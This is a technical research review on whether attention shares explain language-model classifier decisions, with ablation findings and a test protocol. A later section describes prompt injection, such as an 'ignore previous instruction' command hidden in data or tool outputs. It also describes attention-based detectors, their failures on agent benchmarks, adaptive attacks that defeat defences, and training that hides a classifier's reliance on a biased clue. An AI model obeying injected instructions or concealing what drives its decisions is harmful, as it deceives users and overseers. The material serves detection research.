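In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) measured attention to added context and then masked it. They adapted the language model Gemma 2 2B to label toxic comments without changing its weights. One method placed learned vectors in front of the input. Another, prefix tuning, supplied learned keys and values to every layer.

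Attention to the 20 learned input vectors peaked at 25.2% in layer 7 and fell to 2.1% in the last layer, while attention to the 500 prefix positions rose from 52.3% to 94.0%. Masking either the vectors or the prefix returned accuracy to the level of the unadapted model, so the improvement depended fully on the added context in both cases, even though the shares of attention were very different. The two models also differed in the number of learned vectors and in their random seeds, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method leads to more attention.

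Masking the prefix is almost certain to produce this outcome. The prefix vectors enter the model only through attention, so a mask that covers every position and layer turns the adapted model back into the original one. The result confirms that the mask works, but it gives little evidence about whether a high attention share predicts that the answer depends on a region.

Aleksandrov and colleagues also used padding of the same length as the added context as a placebo. The padding changed the model's internal states and lowered its performance, so a change in internal states does not prove that the model uses the added content. They tested this more specifically by patching internal states. Adding the average state change from prefix tuning to the unadapted model recovered about 2% of the improvement, the same as adding a random vector of equal length. Copying each input's own state difference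 at layer 20, however, closed 83 to 92% of the gap between differently adapted models' next-token predictions. Patching only an average may therefore miss a real dependence.

### Why the studies reach different results

The studies measure different things. *Characterize Then Distill* measures one head's own effect, so other heads can't make up for a loss inside that head. Khan and colleagues tested whether the whole classifier could still answer when the markers couldn't attend directly to the text, and every other token could help make up for that loss. Both results can hold in the same model, because a head may act entirely through the text it attends to even if the answer stays the same without that head.

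It also matters whether the blocked content is available elsewhere. No other part of the input contains the information in a learned prefix, so a full mask removes that information. In Laya, other tokens can also hold content from the judged text.

An intervention can also have effects that accuracy doesn't show. Accuracy was 90.3% before and after the block, so about as many answers were right, but margins may have shrunk, or new errors may have been offset by corrections. A loss of 0.25 in the margin, which *Characterize Then Distill* could detect, might leave a classifier's accuracy unchanged.

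### A short test protocol

1. State which region the answer should depend on and choose the margin as the main outcome. Select layers and heads on one set of items and test them on another.
2. Run an empty block and copy a layer's own states back into it. Neither should change the scores beyond rounding.
3. Replace the region with filler of the same length, and in a second version with evidence for a different answer. If the margin hardly moves, check whether other text repeats the evidence.
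4. Block the decision token from the region in successive windows of layers, then in all layers. Include any layers between the encoder and the scores.
5. Block all other tokens outside the region from it as well. If only this wider block changes the answer, the content takes an indirect route.
6. Repeat each block on other connections in the same layers, matched for the number of tokens and, where possible, for attention.
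7. Measure accuracy on items that the block shouldn't affect. A large drop there means the intervention has damaged the classifier in general.
8. After a null result, remove the most likely substitute, such as the option descriptions in Laya, and repeat the block.
9. Report the change in the margin and the number of changed answers, with bootstrap intervals over items, beside the region's attention share in the same layers.

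## What region shares can and cannot explain about a classifier

Giving a region's share of attention as the reason for a classifier's answer assumes that attention can explain the answer. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether it can. Many of the early experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and had a single attention layer, so their results may not hold for transformers with many layers. A share that doesn't explain an answer can still be useful, for example as a warning that the answer may be wrong, but that use needs different evidence.

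### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties they expected of a faithful explanation. Attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a state h(j) for each word. One attention layer gives each word a weight a(j), and the model computes its answer from the weighted sum Σⱼ a(j) h(j).

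To test the first property, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by two other measures. One was the size of the output's gradient with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means two rankings put 68.5% of word pairs in the same order.

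They also tested a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so that h(j) contains no context. The table gives the mean τ for six of their classification tasks, as a range where the two classes differ:

| Task | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | Simple encoder, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
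| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

The comparison with the simple encoder suggests that the BiLSTM does badly because its state at each position can contain content from the whole text, so the weight on position j is not a weight on word j alone. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suspected that training on classification gives the network no reason to preserve each word in the corresponding state. They tried several remedies, such as adding the word's original vector to its state or penalising the distance between the two, and concluded that attention can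 give faithful explanations of recurrent models when such remedies are used.

For the second property, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained model and kept everything else fixed. The model originally gave one film review a score of 0.01, meaning clearly negative, with much of the attention on the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, emphasising "was", that also gave 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across their tasks, they very often found such alternative weights for the BiLSTM.

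Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero and measured the effect on the output. They found that large weights do not necessarily mark the inputs that matter most to the prediction, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made two objections to Jain and Wallace, which Tutek and Šnajder summarise. An explanation need not be unique, so a second set of weights with the same prediction does not make the first one wrong. The altered weights should also come from a model that training could produce, not from editing one layer by hand. To look for such models, they trained a second model, a, to copy the predictions of the original, b, with different attention:

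loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ JSD(α_a, α_b)

The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the two attention distributions are, and λ sets its importance. Training seldom produced the kind of misleading attention weights that Jain and Wallace had constructed.

Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this experiment settles much. The second model has to reproduce the first one's mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the text. A large difference in attention could also mean that the second model found another good explanation.

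The objection about training has limited force for an analyst with one trained classifier. It concerns whether a different model would have different attention, while the analyst wants to know whether this model's answer depends on the text it attends to. The objection about uniqueness matters more. If other shares would have produced the same answer, the observed share can still describe a real step in the computation, but it can't be the only possible reason for the answer.

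According to Tutek and Šnajder, Pruthi and colleagues added a term to the training objective that kept attention away from chosen words while the model stayed accurate. A developer could therefore train a classifier that uses a biased clue but gives it little attention. A low share is not evidence that a classifier does not use a region, especially when someone had a motive to lower that share.

### What carries over to transformers with many layers

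Altered weights kept the prediction in recurrent models partly because attention mattered little there. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared accuracy with learned attention and with uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight:

| Dataset | BiLSTM, uniform | BiLSTM, learned | DistilBERT, uniform | DistilBERT, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 66.7% | 59.9% | 77.9% |
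| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 80.4% | 80.7% | 77.0% | 87.1% |
| Quora (question pairs) | 82.9% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 88.8% |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 87.4% | 87.2% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 82.3% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 84.2% |

Learned attention adds at most 0.8 points in the BiLSTM, so it is not surprising when the model keeps its prediction after its attention weights are shuffled. In DistilBERT, a transformer, learned attention adds 18 points on MultiNLI but only 1 to 2 points on sentiment. The comparison is uneven because the BiLSTM loses one attention layer and DistilBERT loses all of them, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that a transformer's attention can be changed without affecting its predictions, particularly when the task is to compare two texts.

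The weak correlations are also harder to interpret in a transformer. Neely and colleagues compared five other explanation methods with attention and with one another. Attention was the outlier in the BiLSTM, where the other methods had an average τ of 0.43 with one another but only 0.18 with attention. In DistilBERT, for which they used attention rollout, the other methods agreed slightly better with rollout (0.17) than with one another (0.11).

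They conclude that agreement between explanation methods doesn't measure an explanation's quality, since many rankings of the same words may be equally faithful. Correlation with gradients, whether weak or strong, is therefore poor evidence for or against attention as an explanation of a transformer. Blocking connections or replacing text tests the classifier directly, without using another explanation method as the standard.

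Mixed states are as much a problem in transformers as in recurrent models. The residual stream preserves each token's original vector, much like one of Tutek and Šnajder's remedies, but attention still adds content from other tokens.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* used linear algebra to show that different attention weights can also produce the same output in a transformer head. A head's output depends on its weights only through the weighted sum of the value vectors, which have 64 components in BERT-base. For an input of 128 tokens, keeping the output the same sets 64 conditions on the weights, and keeping their sum at one sets another. That leaves at least 63 independent ways to change the 128 weights without changing the output.

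Region shares can change in the same way. Suppose the vectors from three regions have one component each, with a value of 2 for relevant text, 1 for distractors and 0 for structural tokens:

| Attention row | Relevant | Distractor | Structural | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |

The relevant share triples and the output stays at 0.8. A trained head can't produce every such row, because its scores come from a single query and the existing keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about trainable models also applies here, since the second row may be possible in theory but never occur in practice. But the example shows that we can't read a share of 10% as the fraction of the output that the relevant text supplied.

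Adding up weights over a region removes some of these problems. If the whole review is one region, its share stays the same when attention moves from "waste" to "was". Errors on single tokens also partly cancel. If each token's weight overstates or understates its importance at random, the relative error of a 25-token total is about a fifth of that of one token.

Summing over a region does not cancel errors that all go in the same direction, however many tokens the region has. If a question region has absorbed content from a distractor, all its tokens may carry some of it. A region's total share also can't show whether the region supported or opposed the answer.

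### Testing the direction of an effect

Most of these experiments ask whether large weights belong to important words and ignore the direction of the effect. An attention weight is never negative, but the word with the highest weight may make the predicted answer less likely. Liu and colleagues designed the faithfulness violation test to catch such cases. It takes the word or image region x* with the largest weight in absolute value, removes it, and measures the change in the probability of the predicted answer ŷ:

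ΔC = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without x*)

If the explanation gave x* a positive weight, removing x* should lower the probability, so ΔC should be positive, and a negative ΔC is a violation. For methods that can assign negative weights, a violation is any case where the weight and ΔC have opposite signs.

Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine explanation methods, nine datasets and eight model architectures. They removed words by deleting them, setting their attention to zero or replacing them with a mask token, and averaged the results across the three. Most methods had a problem with violations, and raw attention was among the worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the violations considerably.

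The models tested on text alone were recurrent or convolutional networks with an added attention layer. The two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about pictures. The violation rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a text transformer would fail the test. But the violations have the same cause in every architecture, which is that a softmax can't produce a negative weight.

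An analyst can run the test on a region by replacing it with neutral filler of the same length. Suppose a classifier labels a message "technical" with a probability of 0.70, and its decision token gives 45% of its attention to a distractor and 20% to the relevant text. If replacing the distractor raises the probability of "technical" to 0.85, then ΔC is −0.15, and the distractor was lowering the probability of that label even though it had the largest share of any content region. If the probability instead falls to 0.40, the distractor supported the label.

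The shares can be exactly the same whether the classifier reached its answer despite the distractor or partly because of it, and these two outcomes have opposite meanings for a study of distraction. The analyst should report the average size of ΔC along with the violation rate, because the rate counts a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 0.3.

A large region can also contain words for and against an answer, such as praise and a complaint in one review. The region's share includes attention to both, so separating them requires a signed measure such as the direct effect d(j).

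### Shares as predictors

A detector only has to score bad cases differently from good ones, so it can use a region share that doesn't affect the classifier's answer, as long as the share changes when something goes wrong.

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses attention to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that a language model is supposed to process as data. For example, a sentence to be rated for sentiment might end with an order to ignore the task and print "hacked". In some heads, the last input token attends much less to the original instruction when such an attack is present, which the paper calls the distraction effect. Attacks that succeeded more often drew more attention away from the instruction.

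To find the useful heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding a simple "ignore previous instruction" command. They kept a head if its attention to the instruction satisfied

μ_normal − k σ_normal > μ_attack + k σ_attack

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the sentences, and k is 4 by default. With standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, for example, the means have to differ by more than 0.28. The average attention of the selected heads to the instruction is the focus score, and a score below a threshold raises an alarm. The detector needs no extra run of the model.

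They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance. On two collections of attacks and five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, they reported AUROC improvements of up to 10.0% over all earlier detectors. They also reported that heads chosen using the random sentences work on other datasets.

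That last result did not hold in a more realistic setting. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on AgentDojo, where attacks are hidden in the output of tools that a language model calls during a task. Detection was close to chance for most model families. They attribute this to the long, structured tool outputs, which violate the method's assumptions about attention.

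The dilution formula suggests how length alone could do this. According to Kawasaki and Lee, the public code for Attention Tracker does not use the instruction's raw share, as the published formula does, but a form of content share:

focus = share(instruction) / [share(instruction) + share(data)]

Suppose the instruction has 20 tokens, and each gets five times as much attention as a data token. With 100 tokens of harmless data, the focus is 100 / (100 + 100) = 50%. With 2,000 tokens, it is 100 / (100 + 2,000) ≈ 5%, although no one has attacked the model. A threshold set on short inputs would flag nearly every long one. Kawasaki and Lee also corrected a tokenization bug in the code, which had misplaced the boundaries between regions for some models.

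Their own detector, AttnDA, keeps the focus of every head and learns a weight for each from labelled attacks and harmless inputs:

w(l,h) = (μ_attack − μ_normal) / [(1 − ε)(σ²_attack + σ²_normal) + ε]

score = Σ w(l,h) × focus(l,h), summed over all l and h

A head gets more weight if its focus differs strongly between the two groups and varies little within each. The ε term keeps the weight from becoming extreme when the variance is tiny. Unlike Attention Tracker, AttnDA can also use heads that attend more to the instruction during an attack. Versions that took correlations between heads into account did worse, falling to chance on data from other sources.

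AttnDA detected attacks better than Attention Tracker on the benchmarks with tools and agents, but detectors trained on other data still did poorly on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee recommend such classifiers only where training data from the intended setting is available. Some of their test sets are also small or unbalanced. They used 25 and 26 samples from two parts of AgentDojo, and another benchmark had 992 attacks but only 16 harmless inputs.

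Other detectors also use attention. Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024) detects statements that the supplied context does not support, and AttnTrace looks for the planted texts behind an answer. Any such detector may also fail against an attacker who adapts to it, since Hung and colleagues report that attacks designed for defended systems have already defeated many defences.

To predict a classifier's errors from region shares, researchers should train a detector on one part of the data and test it on inputs from the setting where the classifier will run. They should compare it with two simple baselines, input length and the classifier's own margin. Length matters because long documents can lower the relevant share and cause errors for separate reasons. If the detector doesn't outperform both baselines, the test hasn't shown that region shares add any information about errors.

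### A difference between models is not a difference between cases

Training that makes a model more reliable can also change its region shares. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a format that puts every instruction and every piece of data in a labelled block. A separate execution block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. Some training examples included up to three distractor instructions. On two prompt-injection benchmarks, attacks on the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.1% and 5.6% of the time, compared with 100% and 99.2% for a conventionally trained model.

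They then measured the attention of the final generated token in both models. In one example, the prompt contained three instructions, to summarise, to count words and to translate, and the execution block named only the counting task. In layer 31 of the 3-billion-parameter models, the attention was:

| Measure | LLMON training | Conventional training |
|---|---|---|
| Target instruction | 23.4% | 14.5% |
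| Distractor instruction with the highest share | 5.6% | 47.5% |
| Target's part of all attention to instructions | 71.4% | 17.3% |
| Leakage, the share on all distractor instructions and data | 9.9% | 49.9% |

The last row is inconsistent with the others. In the conventional model, a second distractor instruction received 21.8%, which brings the total for the two distractor instructions to 69.3%, well above the stated leakage of 49.9%. The published figures probably use different denominators or orders of averaging. Either way, the conventional model attends far more to distractors.

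The contrast also appears in averages over all the distractor examples, but its size depends on the layer. In layer 28, the target received 87.2% of the attention to instructions after LLMON training and 37.7% after conventional training. In layer 39, the last layer, it received 28.0% and 17.2%, so an analysis of that layer alone would have missed most of the difference.

Both models received the same tokens, but the conventional model had learned ordinary chat templates instead of the LLMON format. Its attention to distractors may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar markers. Shbita and colleagues state that their measures correlate with output quality but do not establish a causal mechanism. The correlation comes from comparing two models, so it does not show whether a single model makes more errors on prompts where it attends more to distractors.

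In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied single instructions given to world action models, which control robots by predicting both video and movements. Each test scene had several objects, and its instructions named different targets, such as a brown cup or a multicoloured one. The relevant region was the words that distinguished an instruction from the others for that scene. They measured the attention from image patches to these words, averaged over all heads and layers, and counted how often the robot succeeded in 20 attempts.

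Ji and colleagues tested 24 instructions on two versions of the model, which gave 48 pairs of average attention share and success rate. The rank correlation was −0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.250 to 0.212. A strong relationship between average share and success is therefore unlikely in these data, but the interval is wide enough to include a weak one, as they point out. An average over all heads could also hide a few that matter, and the attending positions were image patches, not a decision token.

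In their comparisons between models, the average share was an unreliable sign of improvement. One round of training raised success on a set of 36 instructions from 7.2% to 44.9%, with no significant change in the share. A different method raised success on another benchmark from 5.1% to 65.1%, and the share rose by 17%. After longer training of the first kind, the share fell by 21%, although a linear classifier could now identify the instructed object from the model's internal states more accurately (77.5% against 51.5%).

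In all these cases, patches of the correct object came to attend more to the distinguishing words than patches of the other objects did. Averaging over all patches hides this shift, but the shift itself, measured over layers 1 to 10, did not correlate with success across instructions either (correlation −0.021). The strongest evidence about what controlled the robot came from an intervention by Ji and colleagues. Amplifying the part of the internal state that marks the instructed object raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0% without any training.

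An answer can also depend on parts of the network that have no attention row. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies a yes-or-no decision of this kind. The experiments add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a language model's internal state and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. In Gemma3-27B, the detection rate was at least 32% for 242 of 500 concepts. Without an injection, the model did not claim to detect one.

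Interventions traced detection to the feed-forward parts of layers about 70% of the way through the network. By default, one group of features there promotes the answer "no". Features in earlier layers respond to the injected vector and suppress that group. Attention may well help bring the information to the right position, but region shares can't show what the feed-forward parts then do with it. Two inputs with identical shares could therefore get different answers.

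### Sentences a region share supports

Words such as "ignored", "relied on" and "was distracted by" describe what an answer depended on, so they need an intervention. "Attended to" is safe if the report also names the heads, layers and inputs. The table gives examples with invented numbers:

| A report may write | It may not write on the same evidence | What the second sentence would need |
|---|---|---|
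| "Averaged over all heads and layers, the decision token gave the message 12% of its attention." | "The message accounts for 12% of the decision." | No measurement of attention can support it; a report could give the change in the margin after replacing the message |
| "The signature received no attention from the option markers in the local layers, where it lies outside the window." | "The classifier ignored the signature." | Replacing the signature with other text leaves the margin unchanged |
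| "After we added 800 tokens of filler, the message's share fell from 23% to 11%, while the log ratio stayed the same." | "The filler distracted the classifier and caused the errors." | A test that blocks attention to the filler and repairs the errors, with a matched control |
| "The distractor's share was 31% in wrong answers and 18% in correct ones, at equal input length." | "The classifier was wrong because it attended to the distractor." | Blocking or replacing the distractor corrects these answers more often than a matched control |
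| "On held-out messages from the same help desk, the distractor's share predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.74." | "A high distractor share reveals errors in any document." | Tests on other kinds of documents, with length and margin as competitors |
| "After further training, accuracy rose by 9 points and the message's share rose from 12% to 20%." | "Training improved accuracy by directing attention to the message." | An intervention on attention in both versions, since the share can rise, fall or stay the same as a model improves |
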